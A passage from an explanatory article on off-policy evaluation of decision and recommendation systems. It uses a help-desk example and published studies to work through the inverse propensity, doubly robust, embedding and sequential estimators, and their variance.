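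In other tests, editors sometimes forced an article onto the page without the log recording it. This changed the live click rates from day to day, but by roughly the same factor for each system. Replay was therefore better at comparing systems than at predicting the click rate each would get.

Changing news is a more serious problem for candidates that learn. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) notes that an article is typically active for a few hours to two days, and that its click rate falls during that time. With 20 articles, replay lets the candidate learn from only one visit in 20, while the articles age at their normal speed. A candidate that needs many visits to learn will therefore perform worse in replay than in live use. A longer log doesn't help, because the later visits involve different articles.

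Choosing actions uniformly at random can also waste data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a candidate system that recommends only the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations drawn from ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate as a log of 100,000 drawn uniformly from the catalogue.

Bottou and colleagues showed on Bing that fairly mild randomness can be enough. An ad needed a minimum score to appear above the search results. For each page in the experiment, the software multiplied these minimum scores by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. Because the researchers planned to change only the distribution of this multiplier, they could calculate the weights from its probabilities under the new and old settings, without calculating the probability of each possible arrangement of ads.

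"Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems" (Bottou et al., 2013) uses 22 million Bing result pages, collected over five weeks with randomised minimum scores for prominent ads, to estimate how the number of ads, clicks and revenue would have changed if those scores had been about 18% lower. Bing had run that lower setting on another share of the traffic during the same weeks, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. Randomising the scores slightly increased the number of prominent ads but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

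### What the live system has to record

IPS needs the situation, the action, its propensity and the reward. Agarwal and colleagues built a service at Microsoft that records the first three at the moment of decision, under an identifying key, and adds the reward when it arrives. The log has to store the situation as it was then. If it only points to a customer record that another program later updates, the candidate will be scored on information that nobody had at the time.

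The propensity is easy to record when the decision is made but can be hard to reconstruct later. On MSN, the software picked an article at random 33% of the time and its preferred article otherwise. With ten articles available, the preferred one would have a propensity of 0.67 + 0.033 = 0.703, and each of the others 0.033. These figures change whenever someone adds an article or adjusts the share of random choices.

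Agarwal and colleagues introduced common faults into a day of MSN data, trained a system on the damaged log, and compared its estimated performance with an estimate from separate, undamaged data. When they introduced no faults, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

| Fault | How the researchers imitated it | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Another program changes the stored inputs | Replaced 20% of browsing histories with default values | 1.2 times |
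| Rewards arrive faster for some actions | Moved clicks on the two most popular articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 times |
| Inputs go missing | Removed information about the user's demographics | 2.4 times |
| An editor overrides the software, and the log pairs the editor's choice with the software's propensity | Overrode 10% of the actions | 3.0 times |
| The chosen action ends up among the inputs | Added a feature marking the chosen article | 8.7 times |

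These errors don't shrink as the log grows. The override error is especially easy to make because it is correct to record what the user finally saw. But the propensity then has to be the probability that the whole process, including the editor, would show that article.

A simple solution to delayed rewards is to wait equally long for every case. MSN allowed ten minutes for a click and recorded a zero if none came.

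### Systems that leave nothing to chance

IPS still works when a candidate always chooses the same action in the same situation, as many do. The weight is 0 when the candidate's action differs from the logged one, and 1 divided by the propensity when they match. For the candidate that always sends B, the desk gives a weight of 10 to each of the 100 customers who got B and a weight of 0 to the other 900.

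The same method works for a randomised candidate if the shadow run recorded only its proposals, not its probabilities. At the help desk, each of the 108 successes in the A–A group counts as 1/0.9 and each of the 56 in the B–B group counts as 10, which again totals 680. This version is noisier because it ignores the unmatched rows.

The serious problem arises when the incumbent never randomizes its choices. *Breaking Determinism* (Yeom, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) shows that if neither system uses any randomness, every weight is 1 or 0, so IPS adds up the rewards from the cases where the systems agree and counts every disagreement as a reward of 0. As long as rewards can't be negative, no candidate can appear better than the incumbent. If the help desk had always sent A, a candidate that always sends B would get an estimate of 0.

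Sometimes the outcome of one action reveals what other actions would have led to. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes before intervening when a machine stopped responding. Its records therefore showed what would have happened with any shorter wait, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate, without randomized wait times, that choosing better ones would cut wasted time by 19%. Once the new system intervenes after two minutes, however, its records can't show whether the machine would have recovered in the third.

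### Estimating the weights without logged propensities

Online advertising usually lacks both randomness and recorded propensities, because the ad with the highest score wins the auction. Yeom and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER instead use the variation in rival ads' scores as the source of randomness. From past auctions, they estimate how the best rival score varies, and then the probability that an ad with a given score would only just win. The weight is this probability at the candidate's score for the ad divided by the probability at the incumbent's score.

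They compared the estimates with a two-week A/B test of two models for predicting clicks. Their method correctly predicted whether the new model would raise or lower the click rate 92.9% of the time, against 78.6% for a simpler version that assumes a standard shape for the distribution of rival scores. The comparison appears to be by day, so the methods would have been right on 13 and 11 of the 14 days, respectively. Both methods had nearly the same typical error in estimating the size of the change. In a separate simulation, both got the direction right every time, but all six candidates were better than the incumbent, so always predicting an improvement would have done equally well.

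NAVER now uses the method to decide which models to A/B test, and has already blocked one with a low score. This saves money, but nobody will find out whether the blocked model would have done well, just as a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) proposes using another source of randomness, users' choices of which items to click.

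At Meta, a ranking model's choice passes through auctions, audience targeting and business rules before anyone sees an ad, and the logs don't record all these steps. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use a shadow run to help estimate the weights. They collect the ads each candidate system would have chosen and train a classifier to predict, from the user and the ad, which system chose the ad.

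The help desk example shows why this works. Combining the 1,000 replies the incumbent sent with 1,000 proposals from the candidate gives 900 B replies, 800 from the candidate and 100 from the incumbent, so the weight for B is 800/100, or 8. Of the 1,100 A replies, 200 came from the candidate and 900 from the incumbent, so the weight for A is 200/900, or about 0.222. These are the correct weights, and calculating them required no recorded propensities. Counting no longer works when users and ads differ in thousands of ways, so Malmir and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead. This still relies on the recorded details capturing whatever influenced both the choice of ad and the click.

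They tested the method on five candidates that had each served part of Meta's live traffic, so they knew the actual click rates. Over 50 random subsamples of the data, IPS with the estimated weights picked the best candidate 24% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Combining the weights with a reward model raised this to 44%.

The combined method's estimates of the click rates were off by about 2% on average, which was too large an error to tell such similar candidates apart. A reward model trained with the weights estimated an average difference of 0.15% between its top two candidates, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Malmir and colleagues concluded that an A/B test would have to decide between them.

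## How noisy are the estimates, and what does it cost to reduce the noise?

Weighting gives the right answer, 0.68, on average, but the estimate from a single log can be far off. The 100 or so customers who got reply B account for 560 of the 680 weighted successes. One more success with B would raise the estimate by 0.008, compared with 0.001 for one more success in a live test on 1,000 customers.

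### The variance of the weighted estimate

IPS averages n independent values of wr, so its variance is the variance of one such value divided by n:

Var(V̂) = (E[w²r²] − V(π)²) / n

The help desk's rewards are 0 or 1, so only the successes contribute to the first term:

E[w²r²] = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.222² + 0.1 × 0.7 × 8² ≈ 0.03 + 4.48 = 4.51

Subtracting 0.68² leaves a variance of 4.04 per logged case. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the seven-point advantage the desk hopes to detect. If the candidate had answered 1,000 customers itself, the standard error would have been √(0.68 × 0.32/1,000), or about 0.015. The variance per live case is 0.218, so the 1,000 logged cases give about as much precision as 54 live ones. The desk would need about 18,600 logged cases to match 1,000 live ones.

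Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, split this variance into three parts. With σ² for the variance of the reward once we know the situation and the action, it is

n Var(V̂) = E[w²σ²] + Varₓ(E[wμ | x]) + Eₓ[Var(wμ | x)]

The first part of the noise is luck in the outcomes, which comes to 1.35 at the help desk. The second comes from differences between situations, and is zero because the customers are alike. The third is luck in which reply each customer got, and comes to 2.69, or two-thirds of the total. It arises because the incumbent might happen to send B to 110 customers instead of 100. The desk knows how many customers should get B on average, so it can remove most of this part. The luck in the outcomes is harder to reduce, because that takes more customers who got B.

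### Effective sample size

A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information as the weighted log:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. At the help desk it is 1,000²/6,444, or about 155. That is more than 54 because the formula suits a version of the estimate that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. For that version, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) describes the log as equivalent to n_eff cases from the candidate itself.

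The effective sample size can be badly wrong when the log is missing the important cases. Suppose the incumbent sent B to only one customer in 10,000. A log of 1,000 customers would then have a 90% chance of containing no B replies. In that case every weight would be about 0.2, so the effective sample size would be the full 1,000. The desk would get an estimate of 0.12 with an apparent standard error of 0.003, although the candidate's true value is still 0.68. The average weight would reveal the problem, since it would be 0.2 when it should be 1. The desk would do better to calculate the expected squared weight from the two systems' probabilities, which gives an effective sample size of 0.16.

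How large does a log need to be? Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the answer is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight when the candidate chooses the action:

D = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The estimate can easily be far off with well under e^D cases, and is probably close with well over e^D. At the help desk, D is 1.36 and e^D is about 4, so the log has comfortably more cases than the method needs to start working, but too few for a precise estimate.

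The threshold grows exponentially with the divergence. One of their examples uses tosses of a fair coin to estimate what would happen with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If each case consists of 100 tosses, the formula gives about 3,700 cases. With 200 tosses per case, the divergence doubles and the formula gives about 14 million. These are rough orders of magnitude. A calculation from the variance would require about 2.8 million cases for 100 tosses. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the variance squares the weights, which lets rare, very large ones dominate, while the divergence takes their logarithms, which dampens them.

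Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the variance estimated from the log to decide whether the log is long enough. In the coin example, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million cases, even where the actual error was large. They suggest simulating many logs, finding the largest weight's share of the total in each, and requiring the average share to be below about 0.01. The help desk passes with 0.008. If B went to one customer in 10,000, the average share would be about 0.09, so the test would catch the problem. If B went to one in a million, though, the share would be about 0.002 and the test would wrongly pass. (They give a similar counterexample themselves.)

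### Capping the weights

The simplest remedy for large weights is to replace any weight above some limit M with M:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M) rᵢ

With M = 4, the help desk's standard error falls from 0.064 to 0.031. But the B outcomes now count half as much as they should, so the expected estimate is 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40. This bias makes the candidate look far worse than the incumbent, and a longer log would reduce the standard error without correcting the bias.

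Capping the weights at 4 would reduce the total error only if the log had fewer than about 40 rows. For 1,000 rows the best cap is about 7.9, which hardly changes anything. A common suggestion is to set the cap, M, to √n, and *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2024) includes this rule in its tests. Here √n is about 32, so neither weight would change.

Capping works better when large weights are rare and contribute little to the candidate's value, but at the help desk, the reply with the large weight contributes 82% of that value. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the estimate, so the direction of the error it introduces is known.

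### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Self-normalising is a gentler remedy, which replaces n with the sum of the weights:

V̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If 110 customers happen to get B, IPS gives 0.73, as before. But the weights add up to 1,078 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 1,078 brings the estimate back to 0.68. The standard error is then about 0.037, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 160 live cases, instead of 54.

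The estimate also stays within the range of the rewards, unlike the IPS estimate. In a log of 20 customers where four received B and it worked every time, IPS would give a success rate of at least 1.6.

In exchange, the desk accepts a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. In a log with a single row, the weight cancels out and leaves only the reward, so the expected estimate is the incumbent's 0.61. With 1,000 rows, the bias is negligible here, and self-normalising is clearly worth it.

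### Using a reward model alone

The direct method skips the weights and averages a reward model's predictions, r̂(x, a), over the actions the candidate might take:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

This works well if the model is just the observed success rate for each reply. The estimate averages 0.68, and the standard error is again 0.037.

Now suppose the model doesn't distinguish between the replies and predicts the overall success rate, 0.61, for both. The estimate is then 0.61, with a standard error of only 0.015 because the model draws on all 1,000 outcomes, even though 900 of them are for the wrong reply. A 95% confidence interval would run from 0.58 to 0.64 and miss the true value. With 100,000 rows, it would run from 0.607 to 0.613.

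This mistake is easy to avoid with two replies, but with thousands of actions a model has to generalise from common actions to rare ones. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that developers usually fit the model without considering the candidate, so it may be most accurate for actions the candidate would seldom take.

Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, tested this on public data. They used labelled plots of forest to create a decision problem where each action is a guess at the forest type and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. The labels show what reward every possible guess would earn, so they knew the candidate's true value, 0.729. The direct method's interval, 0.679 to 0.688, missed this value. The intervals from IPS and the doubly robust method described below included it, but were about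 six times as wide. In simulations, the direct method's error stayed at about 0.10 as the log grew from 500 to 50,000 rows.

The paper reports the same pattern in click data from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, but that evidence is weaker. The direct method's interval, 0.00438 to 0.00474, excludes the candidate's measured click rate of 0.00420. If that rate comes from about 10,000 views, like the log the paper describes, it represents 42 clicks and has a standard error of about 0.00065, so the true rate could easily lie inside the interval.

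The error can also favour particular candidates. In another simulation by Lee and colleagues, choosing a message for each customer was no better than sending everyone the best one. With 20 messages to choose from, the direct method estimated a gain of up to 32% for a personalised system, because the system picked whichever message the model overestimated for that customer. The doubly robust estimate of the gain was slightly negative.

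### The doubly robust estimate

The doubly robust method starts from the reward model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The bad model predicts 0.61 for both replies, so the estimate starts at 0.61. Customers who got A succeed slightly less often than predicted, which contributes 0.9 × 0.222 × (0.60 − 0.61) = −0.002. Those who got B succeed more often than predicted, which contributes 0.1 × 8 × (0.70 − 0.61) = 0.072. The total is 0.68, so the correction fully removes the model's error.

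The expected estimate is also 0.68 if the reward model is right but the log contains the wrong propensities from the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.2, because the wrong weights multiply prediction errors that average zero.

| | Reward model alone | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Reward model wrong | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Propensities wrong | 0.68 | 0.415 | 0.68 |
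| Both wrong | 0.61 | 0.415 | 0.644 |

So to be right on average, the method needs either the reward model or the recorded propensities to be correct. Dudík and colleagues give the exact size of the bias. If Δ is the reward model's error for an action and ϱ is the action's true propensity divided by the recorded one, the bias is the absolute value of the average of (1 − ϱ)Δ over the candidate's actions. It is zero if either factor is zero everywhere, and small if both are small.

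When both the model and the recorded propensities are wrong, the correction can make the estimate worse. If the true propensity is more than twice the recorded one, the correction overshoots the truth by more than the model's error. For example, if the log recorded B's propensity as 0.04 instead of 0.1, the doubly robust estimate with the bad model would be 0.79, which is further from the truth than the model's estimate of 0.61.

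The help desk's software records its propensities correctly, so the desk doesn't need a reward model to protect against errors in them, but the model still reduces noise. With a perfect reward model the standard error is 0.037, down from 0.064 for IPS. The bad model also gives 0.037, because subtracting almost any sensible baseline from the rewards removes most of the noise caused by chance variation in how many customers got B. A good model matters more when customers differ and the model can predict who will be satisfied.

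Dudík and colleagues compared the three methods on nine classification datasets, hiding the reward of every label except one chosen at random. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust method had lower error than IPS. They used the correct propensities throughout, so the results are evidence that the doubly robust method reduces noise, but not that a good reward model can make up for wrong propensities.

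The desk should fit the reward model on different rows from those it uses for the correction. A model that had memorised the outcomes would leave no errors to correct, and the method would give the same estimate as the direct method. To avoid wasting rows, *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) uses cross-fitting, which divides the log into three parts, evaluates each part with a model fitted on the other two, and averages the results.

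Capping also adds less bias here, because the capped part of the correction falls back on the model's prediction instead of on zero. With the bad model and weights capped at 4, the expected estimate is 0.644, compared with 0.40 for capped IPS, and the standard error is 0.019. Cief and colleagues describe several variants of this idea, including one that drops the correction altogether when the weight is above a threshold.

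Self-normalising, a good reward model and the doubly robust method all have a standard error of 0.037 because all three are limited by uncertainty about B's success rate. The desk has about 100 outcomes for B, and the candidate would send B 80% of the time, so this uncertainty alone contributes 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.037. To reduce the error further, the desk needs more B outcomes or an assumption that lets it use outcomes for other replies to estimate B's success rate.

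### Thousands of possible actions

Relevant outcomes become scarcer as the number of actions grows. If the incumbent picks uniformly from K actions, as in Yahoo's news log, and the candidate always picks one, the effective sample size from n rows is about n/K. With 10,000 rows and 5,000 actions, that is two cases. In simulations with 10,000 rows, Saito and Joachims found that going from 10 actions to 5,000 multiplied the mean squared error of IPS by more than 300.

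Their remedy is to weight features of the action instead of the action itself. They call these features an embedding, which can be as simple as a product category. If e is the embedding, the weight becomes

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

Suppose reply B comes in 100 wordings, which the incumbent uses equally often, while the candidate always uses the same one. The incumbent sends that wording to one customer in 1,000, so that outcome's weight is 0.8/0.001 = 800, and the effective sample size falls to less than two. If the desk groups the wordings together, the weight is 8 again and all 100 B outcomes count toward the estimate.

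The grouped estimate assumes that the wording makes no difference once we know the reply is a B, which Saito and Joachims call the "no direct effect" assumption. This is awkward because the candidate's developers presumably chose the wording they thought was better. If the favourite wording works 80% of the time and B replies average 70%, the candidate's true value is 0.76, but the grouped estimate is 0.68 no matter how long the log is.

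The bias grows as rewards vary more within a group and as the two systems differ more in how they choose within it. Finer groups reduce the bias but bring back the large weights. In one simulation, all 20 features affected the reward, but estimates were most accurate when the researchers left out four of the features.

The squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of the embedding method with 10 actions, and 12 times with 5,000 actions. In this simulation, the incumbent favoured poor actions and the candidate almost always chose the best, so the weights were unusually extreme. On ZOZOTOWN data with 240 items, the embedding method beat IPS in about 80% of resampled logs when an automatic procedure chose the features, but did about as well as IPS when it used all of them.

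If there are no obvious categories, the groups can come from the data. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes each action with features from inside a trained reward model. In *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2025), Chandak, Liu and Lee object that these features are the same in every situation, even though a dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another. Their method learns features of the action and the situation together to balance bias against noise.

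Another option is to assume that the parts of an action contribute separately. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film thumbnail with a choice of characters, title position and title size. If the effects add up, the log must contain examples of each feature but not of each combination. The estimate is biased if, say, a large title helps only when it doesn't cover a face.

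Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use data from other sources, such as other hospitals. They group similar hospitals, estimate what the group has in common from its combined logs, and use a reward model to estimate what is specific to the target hospital. This can help a small hospital a lot if the model captures how it differs from the others.

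### Choosing a method when nobody knows the truth

The desk can calculate these errors only because we have given it the true success rates. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) points out that, in practice, estimating a method's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem. The paper's procedure, SLOPE, needs only an estimate of each method's noise. It orders the methods from the least biased and noisiest to the most biased and least noisy, and draws a wide interval around each estimate. It then picks the last method in the order for which its interval and all the earlier ones share a common point.

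The error of the method SLOPE chooses is provably within a constant factor of the best error bound available, but the factor is at least 12, which can still allow a large error. In the help desk example, suppose SLOPE chooses between IPS and weights capped at 4. SLOPE doubles the usual margin of error, so with 95% margins a typical log gives intervals of 0.43 to 0.93 for IPS and 0.28 to 0.52 for the capped version. These overlap, so SLOPE picks the capped version and its estimate of 0.40. The intervals would separate only with about 1,800 rows or more.

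SLOPE also requires the order of the methods to be known in advance. Cief and colleagues instead adapt cross-validation, which Su and colleagues had ruled out because they had no unbiased, low-noise estimate to compare against. Cief and colleagues split the log at random, apply the method under test to one part, and compare the result with an unbiased estimate, such as IPS, from the other. After ten splits, they choose the method for which the average squared difference plus a margin for noise is smallest.

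On nine classification datasets converted into decision problems, cross-validation avoided choosing the worst of IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust method. On average, it also beat both SLOPE and the procedure from *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection*, which tended to select the direct method even where that method did badly. For tuning a single method, such as choosing a cap, settings recommended by theory, where they existed, generally did best, and cross-validation often matched them.

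For the help desk, cross-validation would probably reject the cap of 4, because the cap's bias of 0.28 is about three times the standard error of IPS on half the log, which is about 0.09. A bias of 0.03 would be too small to notice against that error, and more splits wouldn't help much, because every split reuses the same 100 or so B outcomes.

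## What changes when each action alters the next situation?

So far, each customer has written to the help desk once, and a reply has affected only that customer's reward. When an action also changes the next situation, the log contains only situations that the incumbent's actions led to. An evaluation then has to correct for the mix of situations as well as the mix of actions. Open-loop driving scores don't do this.

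The record of one whole interaction is a trajectory:

s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H

Here sₜ is the state (the situation at step t) and H is the horizon (the number of steps). A policy's value is now its expected total reward. Many papers use a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, and multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, but the help desk counts all rewards equally.

### The weight of a whole trajectory

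The probability of a trajectory is a product. It contains the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each reward and next state. The environment's factors are the same whichever system is acting, so they cancel when we divide the candidate's probability of the trajectory by the incumbent's. That leaves

w₁:H = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H, where wₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

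Multiplying each trajectory's total reward by this weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate if the log has support and correct propensities. The estimate can still be extremely noisy.

Suppose each customer writes about five unrelated problems, and the replies work as often as before. The reward is the number of problems solved, so the incumbent's value is 5 × 0.61 = 3.05 and the candidate's is 3.40. The mean squared weight is 0.9 × 0.222² + 0.1 × 8² = 6.44 for one step and 6.44⁵, or about 11,100, for five independent steps. A million logged conversations therefore have an effective sample size of about 90, and 1,000 have an effective sample size of less than 0.1.

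The reason is that the two systems would hold very different conversations:

| B replies in the conversation | Expected in 1,000 logged conversations | Expected in 1,000 if the candidate were live | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 590 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 328 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 73 | 51 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 205 | 25 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 410 | 910 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 328 | 32,768 |

About 74% of the candidate's conversations would contain four or five B replies, but 63% of logs with 1,000 conversations would contain no such conversation. In those logs the estimate averages 0.86, while the true value is 3.40. In the rare log that includes a conversation with five B replies, four of them successful, that one conversation would add 131 to the estimate, even though the quantity being estimated can't exceed 5.

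Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. Self-normalising the weights often reduces the variance, but they note that it doesn't generally remove the exponential growth.

### Dropping the weights of later actions

The reply to the fifth problem can't affect whether the first was solved. Multiplying the first reward by the weights of the later replies therefore adds noise and no information. Per-decision weighting, which Precup, Sutton and Singh described in 2000, gives each reward only the weights of the actions up to that point:

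V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ w₁:ₜ rₜ

The factors it drops average 1, so the estimate stays unbiased. With a million conversations, the standard error falls from 0.38 to 0.11, which is still large for that many conversations when the candidate's advantage is 0.35.

Per-decision weighting still multiplies the last reward by the full product of ratios, so it makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, as when the outcome is whether a patient survives.

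### Weighting by how often each policy visits a state

Sometimes the past matters only through the current state. Liu and colleagues then replace the product of past weights with a ratio of visits:

weight = [d_π(s) / d_π₀(s)] × [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

where d_π(s) is the share of time the candidate would spend in state s, and d_π₀(s) is the incumbent's share. With five unrelated problems, the candidate's replies don't change which messages arrive, so the first ratio is 1 and no weight exceeds 8. The standard error from a million conversations is 0.0045. Even 1,000 conversations give 0.14, almost as good as a million with per-decision weighting.

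Now suppose the first reply affects the next situation, because customers whose first problem wasn't solved are annoyed when they write about a second. Under the incumbent, 39% of customers would be annoyed, compared with 32% under the candidate. The visit ratio is 0.32/0.39 = 0.82 for annoyed customers and 0.68/0.61 = 1.11 for the others. If an annoyed customer gets B, the weight is 0.82 × 8 = 6.6, whatever the first reply was. Per-decision weighting would give 64 if the first reply was B and 1.8 if it was A. Over all second messages, the mean squared weight is 6.6 with visit ratios and 41.5 with per-decision weighting.

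Liu and colleagues give an example with states arranged in a circle, where one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise. Long trajectories from one policy would be very unlikely under the other, but both policies visit every state equally often, so the visit ratio is 1 everywhere.

In practice the visit ratio is unknown, because the candidate's actions were never carried out. Liu and colleagues estimate it from a consistency condition. If we reweight the logged transitions correctly, the weight flowing into each state must match that state's own ratio. Their method searches for the ratio that minimizes the worst violation of this condition over a set of test functions, which must be rich enough to detect the violations that matter.

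*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) replaces this search with repeated fitting. The method starts with a guess at the ratio, computes what it implies one step later, fits a model to the result and repeats. If the model can represent the true ratio, then with unlimited data each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. When the log doesn't cover every state, a variant counts only the rewards the candidate would receive before first leaving the covered region. This gives an underestimate if rewards can't be negative.

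All these methods fail if the state leaves out something important. Suppose B is useless the second time a customer gets it, but the state records only the customer's mood. In the log, 90% of the customers who got B as their second reply had got A first, so B looks good as a second reply. The candidate would send B twice to 64% of customers, so the visit-based estimate would be too high no matter how long the log was. Per-decision weighting would still be right on average.

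Xie, He and colleagues (2026) describe these methods in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* as different ways of merging histories that are equivalent for the evaluation. Merging never increases the variance of a single reward's term, but it can increase the variance of the total because the errors in different terms may no longer cancel.

The paper's main example is a recommender that builds a list one item at a time, where the reward depends only on which items are in the list. Ten items can appear in about 3.6 million orders. If each choice depends on which items have already been picked but not on their order, the paper's algorithm finds the exact probability of the set by working through its 1,024 subsets.

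### Fitting long-run value backwards

Fitted Q-evaluation applies the direct method from the previous section to sequences. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if the system takes action a in state s and the candidate makes every later choice. It fits the last step first and works backwards.

Suppose each customer has two problems and annoyed customers are harder to help, so that A works for 40% of them and B for 50%. At the second step, the desk estimates these success rates and the usual 60% and 70% for calm customers. The candidate sends B 80% of the time, so the expected value of a second message is 0.68 for a calm customer and 0.48 for an annoyed one.

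At the first step, each logged reply gets a target, which is its own reward plus the value of the state that followed. The target is 1 + 0.68 = 1.68 if the reply solved the problem and 0.48 if it didn't. Averaging the targets gives

Q(A) = 0.6 × 1.68 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 1.20

Q(B) = 0.7 × 1.68 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 1.32

and the candidate's value is 0.2 × 1.20 + 0.8 × 1.32 = 1.296. B is now ahead by 0.12 instead of 0.10, because it also leaves fewer customers annoyed.

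The desk can use averages because it has only two moods and two replies, but an evaluation with dozens of vital signs needs a regression model. Any error in the model's fit at one step then becomes part of the targets for the step before. The model must be able to represent the candidate's true long-run value and also fit the targets computed from earlier, imperfect fits. Researchers call this second requirement Bellman completeness.

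Without it, the procedure can become unstable. Van der Laan and Kallus explain that the regression minimises error over the situations in the log, but the backward step is only guaranteed not to magnify errors when we measure them over the situations the candidate would reach. If the logged situations differ from those, errors can grow as they pass back through the steps.

The uncertainty is also easy to underestimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a procedure for linear models that resamples whole trajectories and repeats the entire backward fit each time. Resampling individual steps would wrongly treat the steps of one conversation as independent.

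### The doubly robust estimate, one step at a time

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the fitted values with weights. They treat each step as a one-step problem whose reward includes the estimate for everything that follows:

V̂ₜ = Σₐ π(a | sₜ) Q̂(sₜ, a) + wₜ [rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The calculation starts with zero after the last step and works back to the first. The desk then averages the results over all trajectories. As in the one-step version, the estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and Q̂ was fitted on other data. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision weighting.

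Good predictions again remove only the noise from the incumbent's choice of actions. The randomness in the rewards and the next state remains, and the product of weights magnifies it. For the five unrelated problems, with a million conversations, perfect predictions reduce the standard error only from 0.11 to 0.053.

In 2016, Philip Thomas and Emma Brunskill developed a version that self-normalises the cumulative weights at each step.

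### When no estimator can do better

Jiang and Li also prove a limit. Suppose we assume nothing about how the future depends on the past, so that every distinct history counts as a separate state. If we add up the reward at the end, the variance of any unbiased estimate from n trajectories is at least

(1/n) Σₜ E[w₁:ₜ² × Var(V(sₜ₊₁) | history and action up to t)]

where t runs from 0 to H, w₁:₀ is 1, and V(s) is the candidate's expected total reward once the history has reached s. The squared products of weights appear in the limit itself, so a cleverer formula can't get rid of them.

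The doubly robust estimate with perfect predictions reaches this limit exactly. For the help desk, the lowest error an unbiased method can achieve with a million conversations is therefore 0.053 if it has to allow for any connection between the problems. Knowing that the problems are unrelated brought the error down to 0.0045.

Allowing some bias doesn't solve the problem in general, since Liu and colleagues cite proofs that the worst-case squared error of any estimator grows exponentially with the horizon. What helps is an assumption about the environment, as a classification in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes clear:

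| Assumption | Correction needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the past may matter | Product of all weights so far | Error can grow exponentially with the horizon |
| The current state contains everything relevant | Visit ratio for that step, times the action's weight | Polynomial growth is achievable |
| The environment's rules also stay the same over time | Long-run visit ratio, times the action's weight | Long, continuing trajectories become usable |

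The log also has to record the state. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient methods exist when we observe every state through which actions have long-term effects. Otherwise, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially.

Even a complete state may not be enough when there are too many states to treat separately. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) considers values that are exactly linear in known features, with a log that covers all the features well. Ordinary regression works for a single step under these conditions, but some problems with many steps need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the horizon.

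*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the required sample size can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, even with a horizon of only three steps, two features and a log that covers the states well. When states include continuous measurements such as blood pressure, the number of states has no limit.

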